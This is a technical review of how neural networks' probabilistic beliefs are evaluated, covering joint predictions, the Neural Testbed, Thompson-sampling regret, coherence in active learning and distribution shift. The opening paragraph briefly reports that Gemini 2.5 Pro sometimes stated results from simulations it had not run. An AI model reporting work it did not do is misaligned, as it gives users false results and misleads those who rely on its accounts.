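GPT-4 answered 29% of the BLInD questions correctly when it worked step by step in words, and 98% when it translated them into a program for a probabilistic solver. Newer models often do not need the solver. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) gave models a prior over eight invented types of protein, the probabilities of various measurements for each type, and the results of up to six experiments. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' final probability for the correct type was at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian agent's. With reasoning, recent models computed the posterior almost exactly. In a harder version that required simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run, but it matched the Bayesian agent once it could execute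 code.

These tests measure whether a model can calculate a posterior from given numbers. In ProbabilityBench, the model has to infer those numbers from examples, which is closer to what the agents in the Neural Testbed do. A tester could combine the two by running each world twice, once with the factor probabilities and the outcome rule stated in the prompt and once with only labelled memos. A perfect reasoner would have zero KL loss in the first version, so any loss there would be a calculation error. The additional loss in the second version would come from having to learn the rule.

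## Checking whether better beliefs give better decisions

Whether a joint prediction is useful depends on the decision. Wen and colleagues give the example of a service that recommends two films to a new user, who belongs to one of two equally common types. The table shows the probability that the user enjoys each film.

| Film | Type 1 | Type 2 | Marginal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
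| B | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

If the goal is for the user to enjoy as many films as possible, the service should recommend C and D, which give an average of 1.23 enjoyable films, compared with 1 for A and B. Marginal predictions are enough for this goal, because the expected total is the sum of the individual probabilities. If the goal is for the user to enjoy at least one film, the service should recommend A and B, since every user almost certainly likes one of them, while 13% of users like neither C nor D. An agent that treated the labels as independent would wrongly choose C and D for this second goal, because it would calculate an 85% chance of success for them and 75% for A and B.

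Wen and colleagues also prove a general bound for payoffs that lie between 0 and 1 and depend only on the action and on τ labels. An agent that picks the best action according to its own joint prediction loses at most √(2d) compared with the posterior agent, where d is the average KL divergence between their joint predictions.

The guarantee is loose. In the earlier example of a coin with bias 0.2 or 0.8 that has landed heads once, the predictions of the agent that treats flips as independent are 0.034 nats from the posterior agent's on the next two flips, so it can lose at most 0.26. Suppose both agents can choose between a sure 0.6 and a bet that pays 1 if those two flips match. The posterior agent gives a match a probability of 0.68 and takes the bet. The independent agent gives it 0.56 and takes the sure payment, which is 0.08 less than the bet's expected payoff.

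The guarantee is too loose to be useful for the Neural Testbed's scores. The lowest loss at τ = 10 was 0.947, which gives a bound of √(2 × 0.947) ≈ 1.38, larger than the payoff's whole range of 1. The best agent's distance from the posterior agent may be much smaller than 0.947, but nobody has measured it.

### From joint predictions to regret

Joint predictions matter more when an agent's actions determine what it learns. The standard model is the multi-armed bandit, in which each of K actions succeeds with its own unknown probability. At each step, the agent picks one action and sees only that action's result. Its regret is how many more successes it would have had, in expectation, by always taking the best action.

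Wen and colleagues use a larger version of the earlier two-coin choice to show how accurate marginals can lead to poor decisions. In an example with 100 coins, the player knows that 99 are fair and one always lands the same way, either heads or tails. The marginal prediction for every coin is a 50% chance of heads. A player who knows which coin is the odd one flips it first, but a player with only the marginals has no reason to prefer it. If that player chooses at random, reaching the odd coin takes 100 flips on average, and because of the delay the player gets about 25 fewer heads on average.

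Thompson sampling is a common way to turn a belief into actions. At each step, the agent draws one environment from its belief, takes the action that is best in that environment, and updates on the result. The agent therefore keeps trying an action as long as it has a reasonable chance of being the best, and stops once the evidence rules that out.

Wen and colleagues' main theorem is about a version of Thompson sampling that needs only simulated outcomes from the agent. Each step works as follows:

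1. Have the agent simulate τ rounds of outcomes, with one success or failure for every action in each round.
2. Update the known prior on these simulated outcomes with Bayes' rule, and draw a success probability for every action from the result.
3. Take the action with the highest drawn probability, and update the agent on the real outcome.

The theorem assumes that at every step, the agent's distribution over the simulated outcomes is on average within ε nats of the exact posterior's. It allows any prior, including one in which the result of one action carries information about others. The regret after T steps is then at most

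√(½ K T log K) + (K/√(2τ)) T + √(2ε) T.

- √(½ K T log K) is the known bound for exact Thompson sampling and represents the cost of learning. It grows more slowly than T, so the cost per step shrinks towards zero.
- (K/√(2τ)) T is the cost of simulating only τ rounds, which may not be enough to identify the best action.
- √(2ε) T is the cost of errors in the agent's joint predictions. It adds the same amount at every step, however long the agent runs.

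The proof replaces the best action with an easier target, the action someone might choose after seeing τ real rounds of outcomes for all K actions. Aiming for this target adds at most K/√(2τ) to the regret per step. An agent with exact joint predictions chooses each action with the probability that it is the target, given the data so far. An error of ε changes these probabilities by at most √(2ε) in total. The remaining regret in a step can be large only if the agent learns a lot about the target in that step, and there are at most log K nats to learn.

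Wen and colleagues say that good predictions on the order of K steps ahead, where K is the number of actions, are enough for efficient exploration. But to keep the term K/√(2τ) in the regret bound constant as K grows, τ must grow in proportion to K². With 1,000 actions and τ = 10, this term is 224 per step, although regret can never exceed 1 per step. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 50 million simulated rounds. The bound is only an upper limit, so it does not show that an agent with poor joint predictions must have high regret. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether a score at τ = 10 predicts regret.

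### The neural bandit

Osband and colleagues tested this with bandits built from the Neural Testbed's generator. They draw an environment at temperature 0.1, then draw a fixed set of random inputs as the actions. The largest version has 1,000 actions with 50-dimensional inputs, and smaller ones have 200 actions with 10-dimensional inputs and 40 actions with 2-dimensional inputs. An action succeeds with the probability the environment gives to label 1 at that input. The agent uses ordinary Thompson sampling. It updates on all its results so far, draws one model from its belief, and takes the action most likely to succeed under that model. Each run lasts 50,000 steps, and each setting has 20 random seeds.

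At this temperature, good actions are usually easy to find. The usual Xavier formula implies that, averaged over environments, about 40% of the actions in the largest version succeed at least 95% of the time. Most of the regret probably comes from the minority of environments where success is rare, and a sample of 20 environments contains only a few of those.

Osband and colleagues found that agents with a lower loss at τ = 10 on the original two-dimensional testbed also had lower regret. They describe this correlation as clear in all three versions and strong in the 50-dimensional one. Marginal loss had no significant positive correlation with regret in any version.

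The correlation is based on six agents. The plots show one point per random seed for each agent, but extra seeds only measure how repeatable an agent's result is. With six independent points, a correlation must exceed 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

The six agents also fall into two groups. The hypermodel and the ensemble with prior functions, the only agents that use prior functions, had much lower losses at τ = 10 than the other four. Prior functions might therefore explain the correlation by helping exploration in some way other than improving joint predictions. The six agents' marginal losses differ by only about 2%, too little to reveal much of a relationship with regret. The experiment shows that agents with nearly equal marginal losses can have different regret, but it is weak evidence that marginal accuracy doesn't matter.

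Langevin sampling would have been the most informative addition to the bandit experiment, because it had the lowest joint loss of any method and doesn't use prior functions. Osband and colleagues left it out of the bandit, where an agent has to keep updating and the method's heavy computation would add up. A test that needs less computation would be to vary the scale of the prior functions in a single ensemble and see whether regret rises and falls with the joint loss.

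The action rule also matters. Thompson sampling explores only as much as the models drawn from the belief disagree. A single network provides no such disagreement, so it always takes the action with the highest predicted reward and can get stuck on a mediocre one. A rule that occasionally picked an action at random would make it try others and might narrow the gap.

The bandits are also closely related to the problems used for tuning. The agents' tuned settings and the ensemble's prior functions already contained information about the generator, which could have improved both joint loss and regret. But the agents were not tuned on regret, and a ranking found in two dimensions could easily have failed to hold in 50.

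### Predictions that conflict with later updates

An agent can give a joint prediction for two labels in two ways. One is to draw models from its belief and average their joint probabilities, as the Neural Testbed does. The other is to take the agent's probability for the first label, update the agent on that label, and multiply by its new probability for the second. The two methods agree for exact Bayesian inference, but may not for an ensemble or a network with dropout. This matters for a bandit agent because it updates after every action. The theorem avoids the problem by assuming accurate beliefs at every step.

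Reason and colleagues measure a related inconsistency. They call a model coherent if its current prediction equals the weighted average of its possible predictions after an update, which is also the requirement mentioned earlier for predictive Monte Carlo. Their incoherence ratio is the squared distance between the current prediction and that average, divided by the variance of the updated predictions. The ratio can be computed without knowing the true environment.

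Suppose a model gives an event a 50% probability. It can buy one of two labels, and it gives each a 50% chance of being yes.

| | Label A | Label B |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction after yes | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Prediction after no | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Average updated prediction | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Incoherence ratio | 0.25 | 0 |
| Information gain, entropy formula | 0.106 | 0.100 |
| Information gain, mutual-information formula | 0.086 | 0.100 |

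The entropy formula subtracts the expected entropy after the update from the entropy of the current prediction. The mutual-information formula subtracts it from the entropy of the average updated prediction. Researchers use the two interchangeably because they are equal for a coherent model, but here they lead to different choices of label.

In one experiment, Reason and colleagues used linear regression with an approximate posterior that ignores correlations between weights. The model started with 25 examples and chose 100 more, one at a time. They compared its average log loss with what it would have been if the examples had been chosen using the exact posterior. The loss was 0.270 nats higher when the model used the entropy formula, 0.156 higher when examples were chosen at random, and only 0.008 higher when it used the mutual-information formula. The entropy formula did worse than random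 choice even though the model's marginals were nearly correct at the start, when its marginal loss was only 0.045 nats above the exact posterior's.

Changing the formula was not always enough. When the noise variance was reduced from 0.8 to 0.1, the initial marginal gap grew to 1.31 nats, and the mutual-information formula did no better than random choice.

Reason and colleagues then used their version of the Neural Testbed, which replaces the joint-prediction score with a choice of new data. Each agent has 24 labelled examples and chooses one of ten batches of five new inputs. With three classes, a batch has 3⁵ = 243 possible labellings, so they could update every agent on all of them and calculate both formulas without randomly sampling labels. They did this in all 1,000 environments. For their approximate posterior agent, the two formulas never disagreed. Five of the eight approximate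 agents gave these results.

| Agent | Incoherence ratio | Decisions where formulas disagree | Cost of a disagreement (nats) | Marginal KL loss before update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-context transformer | 0.010 | 26% | 0.004 | 0.168 |
| Laplace approximation (independent weights) | 0.047 | 38% | 0.027 | 0.269 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 0.010 | 80% | 0.030 | 0.362 |
| Ensemble of eight | 0.018 | 52% | 0.038 | 0.406 |
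| Dropout | 0.117 | 54% | 0.056 | 0.478 |

The excess loss is the average increase in loss from following the entropy formula instead of the mutual-information formula when they disagree. Across the eight agents, it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with marginal loss but only 0.24 with the incoherence ratio. The ratio better predicted how much incoherence distorted the comparison between batches, with an average rank correlation of 0.73. Individual decisions were much less predictable, and the entropy formula's choice was better in 37% to 49% of disagreements, depending on the agent.

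This result need not contradict the neural bandit, where marginal loss did not predict performance. The marginal losses in the newer study differ by almost a factor of three, compared with about 2% in the bandit, partly because half of the newer study's test inputs come from a region without training data. The cost also compares two choices by the same agent, so it does not measure which agent chooses best overall. Reason and colleagues did not score joint predictions, so their study can't show whether joint loss would have predicted the cost better. Calculating the joint loss at τ = 10 for the same eight agents would help to settle this.

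### The case for settling for marginals

Wang and colleagues are the main critics of joint likelihood as a score, because of the weakness they found with random batches. They still recommend testing models on a task that depends on predicted correlations between labels. In this task, transductive active learning, a model chooses training examples to improve its predictions at specified test inputs. In their experiments, it made better use of uncertainty estimates than ordinary active learning. It requires too much computation for routine use, so they also proposed their direct scores for correlations. Wen and colleagues reply that low joint KL loss guarantees good decisions while low marginal loss does not, and that joint loss also works for classification. Dyadic sampling also addresses much of the weakness with random batches.

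Marginals are enough for many ordinary decisions. If a doctor treats each patient separately and learns nothing from the outcomes, each payoff depends on one label, and the guarantee above holds with τ = 1. The film example shows that marginals are also enough when the goal is a simple total.

An agent that learns from a stream of data must store more than its current marginal predictions, even when only marginal predictions count. Suppose one agent has seen no flips of a coin and another has seen 50 heads in 100 flips, both starting from a uniform prior over the bias. Both predict heads with a probability of 50%. After one more head, the right predictions are 67% for the first agent and 50.5% for the second. An agent that stored only its current prediction could not tell which update to make. Wen and colleagues prove a general version for agents that update their parameters without going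 back to old data. If such an agent's total marginal error from now on is at most ε nats, its parameters must retain all but at most ε nats of the information in its past data about the joint distribution of the future labels.

In *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026), Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando argue for a different kind of joint distribution, the probability of an input together with its label. This equals the probability of the input times the probability of the label given the input. They want a network to recognise inputs from outside its training domain. Disagreement within an ensemble is a poor guide to whether an input is from outside that domain, partly because the disagreement among M networks can't exceed log M nats.

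They trained five networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs, and tested them on a mixture in which 20% of the images showed house numbers. They then discarded predictions, starting with the most uncertain, and measured how accuracy improved. Ranking images by ensemble disagreement worked worst, and ranking them by the probability of the most likely class worked better. Multiplying that probability by the true density of the input improved the result substantially, but the true density is unknown in practice.

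The paper also gives the main objections. Densities of complex inputs are hard to learn, and generative networks sometimes assign a higher density to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. A low joint probability is also ambiguous, because either a strange input or an uncertain label can produce it. This debate is about whether an agent should answer at all, and does not directly bear on whether a test should score one label or ten.

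### Exploration and drug discovery

Applied studies use joint predictions for more realistic decisions, but they rarely isolate the effect of the predictions. *Improved Exploration in GFlownets via Enhanced Epistemic Neural Networks* (Muhammad and Lahlou, 2025) adds an epinet to a GFlowNet, a network trained to build objects step by step and produce each one with probability proportional to its reward. On an 8 × 8 grid with four high-reward regions, the epinet learned the target distribution much better than the standard method or a small ensemble. On a 16 × 16 grid with limited training, it did about as badly as the standard method. A variant that picked one of the epinet's fixed prior networks at random, instead of mixing them all, found all four regions. The paper measures distance from the target distribution, so its results show that an epinet can help exploration, but not that better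 joint predictions are the reason.

Researchers at the drug-discovery company Terray Therapeutics come closer to testing the link in *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*. Laboratories test molecules in batches, and 25 near-copies of one promising molecule make a poor batch because if one fails, the rest probably will too. The researchers therefore chose each batch to maximize the expected value of its best result, which depends on how the molecules' results are related.

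They compared three epinets with different prior parts. One was linear, one used random waves, and one was pretrained on functions drawn from a synthetic process. On artificial test functions, the three epinets had similar marginal losses. The epinets with random waves and the pretrained prior had lower joint losses than the linear one, and the pretrained prior did best overall.

The methods ranked in the same order when used to choose molecules. The task was to find strong inhibitors of EGFR, a protein, among 46,000 molecules by choosing 25 in each of 50 rounds. The ten best molecules found with the linear epinet were on average 5.9 times as potent as those found by random selection. The figure was 7.1 times with random waves and 9.0 times with the pretrained prior. A single network that always chose the molecules with the highest predictions achieved 2.8 times.

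This supports the link, but it involves only three epinets, and the researchers measured their joint losses on artificial functions instead of the molecules. Most of the 46,000 molecules were also computer-generated decoys. Their labels came from a process similar to the one used for pretraining, which may have favoured the pretrained epinet. The single network differed from the epinets in its predictions and its selection rule, so comparing them does not isolate the value of joint predictions.

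In another experiment, with 50,000 molecules from the company's own library, the researchers varied how many models they drew from a linear epinet. Selection was worse with 10 models than with 5,000. An ensemble would need 5,000 separately trained networks to supply that many.

A direct test would keep the epinet and the selection rule but draw a new random index for each molecule instead of one for the whole batch. This would leave every marginal prediction unchanged and remove the dependence between molecules. Any loss in batch quality would then be due to the missing joint information.

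## Checking whether results hold outside the generator

The epinets in the last section did well on both artificial functions and molecules, which is what people usually hope for when they ask whether a method generalises. But "generalises" can refer to four different claims, and a good testbed score directly supports only two.

| Claim | What changes | Test it needs |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs | The inputs, within one environment | Labels for inputs outside the training set |
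| New environments | The environment, within one prior | Many rounds, each with a fresh environment |
| Another prior | The way environments arise | A changed generator, with the agents' settings left alone |
| Real data | Everything, and nobody knows the truth | Several real datasets |

The basic test covers both new inputs and new environments, and its score averages over both, while an ordinary held-out test set covers only new inputs. The claim about new environments is about the training procedure and settings if the agent starts from random weights in every round, and about the trained weights if the agent is an in-context network.

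### Changing the generator

To test the claim about another prior, Osband and colleagues changed the random networks that generate the labels. They tried seven activation functions, including ReLU, tanh and the sigmoid, and hidden layers of 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 units. The agents trained afresh on data from each new generator but kept the settings tuned on the original one. Osband and colleagues then measured how strongly the agents' scores on one generator correlated with their scores on another.

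The correlations were very high for joint loss and for regret in the bandit problems. Marginal losses agreed only between similar generators, such as ReLU and leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of replacing them with zero). Between less similar generators, the correlation could be negative, so agents that made better marginal predictions on one tended to make worse ones on the other.

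That reversal is smaller than it sounds, because six of the seven agents had marginal losses between 0.128 and 0.130 on the original testbed. A change of one or two percent is enough to reorder them.

The high correlations for joint loss could come mostly from a gap between two groups of agents. On the original testbed, three agents had joint losses between 0.95 and 1.11, and the other four were between 1.35 and 1.38. If another generator kept this gap but shuffled the agents at random within each group, the expected correlation would still be about 0.94. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the gap persists when the generator changes, but weak evidence about the order within each group.

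The generators were also similar to one another, since all were small, fully connected random networks. Labels from random decision trees would be a harder test because their class boundaries have sharp corners. The test would need to leave the ensemble's prior functions unchanged, because sampling them from the new generator would give the agent information about what had changed.

### Ten real datasets

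Osband and colleagues also compared the seven agents on ten real datasets. The smallest was iris, with 120 training examples of flowers from three species, each described by four measurements. CIFAR-10, a set of photographs, had the largest inputs. The others included wine ratings, German credit records, pictures of clothing and several collections of handwritten characters. The agents trained on 10, 100 and 1,000 examples and on each full training set.

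After tuning, the agents differed significantly in dyadic loss at τ = 10 but not in marginal loss. Across the seven agents, dyadic loss on real data correlated with dyadic loss on the testbed at 0.94 (interval 0.86 to 0.99). The pattern also held when Osband and colleagues used only the full training sets, and it was significant on every individual dataset except iris.

This is the best available evidence that the testbed's ranking carries over to real data, but it comes from only seven agents. For a correlation of 0.94 across seven independent points, the standard formula gives a wider interval, from 0.64 to 0.99. Even that interval is too narrow, because the agents are related. A single network is an ensemble of one, and the two ensembles differ mainly in their prior functions. The gap between the two groups would also produce a correlation of about 0.94 by itself, at least if the dyadic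 losses were spread like the two-dimensional ones. The datasets overlap too, since half of them consist of handwritten characters, and one of those is a copy of another with noise added.

Osband and colleagues retuned every agent for each dataset and training size, so the correlation compares each method's best version on the testbed with its best version on real data. It does not show whether settings chosen on the testbed work well elsewhere. Osband and colleagues also scored many combinations of agent and settings on both the testbed and real data. Combinations that did well on the testbed generally did well on real data, more clearly for joint predictions than for marginal ones. They still do not recommend tuning on the testbed, and say only that it should beat choosing settings at random.

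#### One label in place of a probability

The real datasets have only one label per test input, so Osband and colleagues treated that label as certain. When dyadic sampling repeats an input, all the copies get the same label, which can reward a wrong belief.

Suppose 70% of people would answer "yes" for some input, and an agent predicts this exactly. If a test set contains ten copies of the input, all with the same person's label, the agent assigns probability 0.7¹⁰ to ten "yes" labels and 0.3¹⁰ to ten "no" labels. Its average log loss on the ten labels together is 6.1 nats. A second agent wrongly predicts that everyone would give the same answer, with a 70% chance that it is "yes". Its average loss is only 0.6 nats. If the ten labels were drawn separately, as in a synthetic test, the first agent's probabilities would be exactly right, and the second agent would assign zero probability to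 almost every set of labels.

Osband and colleagues' earlier argument, that high accuracy rules out very random labels, is convincing for handwritten digits but probably less so for wine ratings and credit records, where similar inputs can easily have different labels. The tester could avoid the assumption on data with many human labels per item, such as CIFAR-10H, by drawing a different person's label for each copy of an item.

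The networks were also small, with two hidden layers. Osband and colleagues left out ImageNet and language modelling because these usually need other kinds of model. The ImageNet result in *Epistemic Neural Networks* is some evidence that the epinet's advantage extends to larger networks.

### What a wrong prior costs

A coin example shows how much an agent can lose when its prior differs from the world's, and how quickly data reduce that loss. Suppose coins have biases drawn from Beta(20, 20), which is bell-shaped around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.08, but a misinformed agent assumes the uniform distribution, Beta(1, 1). After h heads in T flips, the posterior agent predicts heads with probability (h + 20)/(T + 40), while the misinformed agent predicts (h + 1)/(T + 2). The correct prior has the same effect as 40 earlier flips, half of them heads, compared with only two for the uniform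 prior.

These are the average KL losses on the next flip, in nats.

| Training flips T | Right prior | Wrong prior | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0123 | 0.0123 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0118 | 0.0726 | 0.0609 |
| 10 | 0.0099 | 0.0389 | 0.0290 |
| 100 | 0.0036 | 0.0049 | 0.0013 |
| 1,000 | 0.00048 | 0.00050 | 0.00002 |

Before any flips, both agents predict 50%, so a score on single flips cannot detect the wrong prior. The misinformed agent's excess loss is largest after two flips. If both are heads, it predicts 75% when the right answer is 52%. The error then gradually shrinks with more data. Going from 100 flips to 1,000 cuts the excess about 70-fold but the posterior agent's loss only about sevenfold, so the wrong prior soon becomes the smaller source of loss.

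A joint score can reveal the wrong prior even without training data. As τ grows, the gap between the two agents' joint losses approaches 1.13 nats, the KL divergence between the two priors. On average, the wrong prior adds at most this much loss in total over an unlimited series of flips.

A testbed ranking is most likely to depend on the generator's prior when training sets are small. Prior functions help most on those sets, so their benefit is probably more sensitive to a change of prior than scores on large sets are.

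Data can't correct every wrong prior. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin's bias is either 0.2 or 0.8, but the coin is fair. After many flips, the agent is almost always nearly certain of one of the two biases, and its loss approaches 0.22 nats per flip instead of zero. The prior has to give some probability to environments near the true one. *Universal priors* makes this condition precise for a problem with count data. It proves that, with enough data, a broad class of "thick" priors, which put enough probability near every possible truth, leads to near-optimal estimates whatever the test distribution.

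### Inputs unlike the training data

Data also correct only the parts of a prior that they give information about. In the regression example used earlier to explain prior functions, nine examples with the input (1, 0) gave no information about the second weight, and more examples with that input would not help. If test inputs then use that weight, predictions depend entirely on the prior for its value. This is a case of covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs changes but the rule from inputs to labels stays the same.

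Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) that careful Bayesian inference can do worse than ordinary training when test inputs differ from the training inputs. They approximated the posterior over a network's weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, an accurate but computationally intensive sampling method, and averaged the sampled networks' predictions. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the average was over five percentage points more accurate than a single trained network. On heavily pixelated images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the single network.

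Their explanation starts with the black corners of handwritten-digit images. A corner pixel is zero in every training image, so the weights attached to it never affect the training loss. Their posterior is therefore the same as their prior, and each sampled network has random values for them. Fog or noise in a test image makes the corners non-zero, and these weights then pass a random signal into the next layer. Ordinary training with weight decay pushes the same weights to zero, so the corners don't affect the network's output. Izmailov and colleagues show that the problem extends to any linear dependence among the input features. On foggy digits, one of their Bayesian networks did no better than guessing, while an ensemble of ten ordinary networks stayed above 90% accuracy.

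This is consistent with the claim that no agent beats the posterior agent on average. If the true rules had random weights on the corner pixels, labels in fog would depend on those weights, and uncertainty would be the right response. But fog doesn't change which digit someone wrote. The prior over weights was wrong about this, and the training data could not correct it. Izmailov and colleagues improved the results with a prior that keeps weights small in directions in which the training images do not vary.

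A standard belief test that trains and tests on the same input distribution would miss this failure. A tester can easily add shifted inputs, because the environment still supplies the right probabilities for them. The version by Reason and colleagues already does this by testing on a cluster of inputs that never appears in training. But the generator still determines what happens in that region. If its rules vary freely there, cautious agents score better, and if its rules don't depend on the new features, agents that ignore those features score better. Judging which case a given application resembles requires knowledge of the application.

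#### Epinets and ensembles under shift

Prior functions create disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, so one might expect them to help under distribution shift. In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) took epinets trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs and tested them on three altered versions of the dataset. One contains photographs selected because they fool a standard classifier, one contains objects outside the training classes, and one adds corruptions such as noise at five levels of severity.

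The epinet had a much lower dyadic loss on the misleading and corrupted photographs than the classifier without it or ensembles of up to 30 classifiers. Its other scores were similar to the plain classifier's or slightly better. Accuracy on the misleading photographs stayed below 10%. The epinet was hardly better than chance at telling unknown objects from known ones, and the plain classifier and the ensemble were more confident about unknown objects than known ones.

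The dyadic result is weaker evidence about shift than it looks, because an agent can gain a lot just by handling exact repeats correctly, without detecting that a photograph is unusual. Lu and colleagues conclude that epinets need a stronger prior to handle unfamiliar inputs.

Approximate Bayesian methods have given more encouraging results than near-exact inference. In *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise sleep stages in recordings from ordinary laboratory mice, then tested the networks on mice with narcolepsy, on recordings from other laboratories and on rats. Of the nine approximate methods tested, those that combined independently trained networks did best. Averaging over models generally improved accuracy and calibration on the shifted data,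 but brought only modest gains on familiar data.

This ranking differs from the Neural Testbed's, where Langevin sampling had the lowest joint loss and plain ensembles did no better than a single network. On the sleep recordings, ensembles did better than the methods that explore around one trained network, including Langevin sampling. The results don't contradict each other, because the tasks differ in almost every respect and Sørensen and colleagues scored single labels. But the difference in rankings is a good reason not to choose a method for shifted data by its joint score on unshifted data.

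Another approach is to let the prior depend on the test inputs. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) propose a prior that becomes less certain when test inputs lie far from the training inputs. They train it on small resampled subsets of the training data, which imitate a range of possible shifts, and report substantially better uncertainty estimates on synthetic and real data. In the basic testbed, test inputs alone carry no information about the environment, so the posterior agent does not update its belief on them. A method like this could therefore do slightly worse on the standard score and still be the better choice under shift.

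### In-context networks under another prior

*Optimal Attention Temperature Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning under Distribution Shift* (2025) finds the same contrast as the wrong-prior example above in networks that do linear regression in context. The network depends less and less on the prior over tasks as the prompt gets longer. But a change in the covariance of the inputs moves its predictions away from the Bayes-optimal ones, because the trained weights reflect the old covariance.

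Ma, Wang and Samworth (2025), in *Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers*, give a general bound. Let π be the training prior and μ the prior in use at test time. The network's squared error under μ, beyond the noise in the labels, is at most

4R√((χ²(μ, π) + 1) ε) + 2 × (the exact posterior's own error under μ).

Here R is a limit on the size of the true average label, and ε is the network's average squared error under π minus that of the exact posterior for π. The quantity χ²(μ, π) + 1 is the average ratio of an environment's probability under μ to its probability under π, taken over environments drawn from μ. Better training reduces the first term. The second term uses the posterior for the wrong prior π, so only more examples in the prompt or a better choice of π can reduce it.

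The bound is not symmetric. For a network trained on coins with uniform biases and tested on Beta(20, 20), χ² + 1 is about 3.6, so a small training error stays fairly small. If the two priors are swapped, χ² + 1 is infinite. The training data then almost never includes a coin with a bias near 0 or 1, so nothing guarantees how the network handles one. A broad training prior is therefore safer than a narrow one, although it makes the network somewhat less accurate when the prompt is short. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses a good design for measuring this tradeoff. It trains transformers on priors with heavier or lighter tails and tests them all on the same shifted tasks.

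Even a broad training prior gives no guarantee for a single environment, because testing on one environment means using a test prior that puts all its probability there. In *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study networks that read a dataset and return an estimate with a confidence interval, for example for the average effect of a treatment. They prove that the intervals contain the true value at the stated rate for nearly all populations drawn from a prior moderately different from the training prior. Extending this guarantee to one fixed population raises the required number of training datasets from roughly K² to exponential in K², where K measures the complexity of the prior.

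Yan and colleagues also tested their network on a benchmark that combines real records of 747 premature infants and their mothers with outcomes simulated from known formulas, so the true effect is known. Without retraining, the network's average error was 0.055, compared with 0.069 for the next best method. One set of children is a small sample of real inputs, but belief tests could similarly take inputs from many real datasets and labels from a known environment.

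### More examples than in training

A network can also receive more examples at once than it did in training. *Universal priors* studies this with transformers that read a list of counts, such as the number of accidents each driver had in a year, and estimate the rate behind each count. These transformers have no information about where each count is in the list, and their attention takes weighted averages over the whole list. Their estimates therefore depend on the proportions of different counts but not on the list's length, so repeating the whole list doesn't change them.

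A transformer trained on lists of length n and given a longer list of length m thus treats it as weaker evidence than it is. In theory, it uses what statisticians call an α-posterior,

prior × likelihoodᵅ, with α = n/m.

Ordinary Bayesian updating has α = 1. To check the prediction, *Universal priors* used a prior simple enough for exact calculation and compared trained transformers with the exact results for different values of α. For each combination of training and test lengths, the match was closest when α was about n/m.

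When the same rule is applied to coins, an ordinary score could miss its effect. Suppose a network trained on 100 flips with uniformly distributed biases is given 1,000 flips, of which 300 are heads. With α = 0.1, it treats them as 30 heads in 100 flips.

| | Exact posterior | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the next flip | 0.300 | 0.304 |
| Standard deviation of the belief about the bias | 0.014 | 0.045 |

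The prediction for the next flip is almost right, but the belief is three times too wide. More data help at first, because they make the observed proportions more accurate, but the improvement eventually levels off. In the experiments, a transformer trained on lists of 512 counts kept improving on longer lists, though the improvement showed signs of levelling off at the longest. The theory does not cover networks that track positions, like the wind-tunnel network, whose errors jumped soon after sequences passed its training length.

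### Which prior a large model holds

In many experiments, small transformers have matched the exact posterior for a prior that the experimenter chose. These results show that training can make a network reproduce the prior behind its training data. They give no information about the prior behind a different model's training data, and they are not enough to conclude that a large language model is also Bayesian or to determine what it believes.

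Nor is it easy to work out a model's prior from its predictions. With a lot of data, different priors lead to nearly the same answer, as the last row of the wrong-prior table shows. With few data, the predictions differ, but they depend on how the model updates as well as on its prior. Suppose a model always predicts heads with probability (h + 20)/(T + 40). It could have a Beta(20, 20) prior and use Bayes' rule correctly. It could also have a uniform prior and give each flip only a twentieth of its proper weight, because

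(h/20 + 1)/(T/20 + 2) = (h + 20)/(T + 40).

The two explanations give the same prediction after every sequence of flips, so more coin questions cannot distinguish them. They still lead to different advice, because the first model is right if most coins are nearly fair, while the second uses its evidence badly whatever the coins are like.

In the small experiments, the experimenter avoids this ambiguity by choosing the training prior. Developers of networks for tabular data can partly do the same because they have the program that generated the training tasks, although Yan and colleagues note that such priors often have no explicit formula. A language model has no such program, and its background knowledge can supply a different prior for each of coins, loans and peer review. Good performance on one of these therefore doesn't remove the need to test the others.
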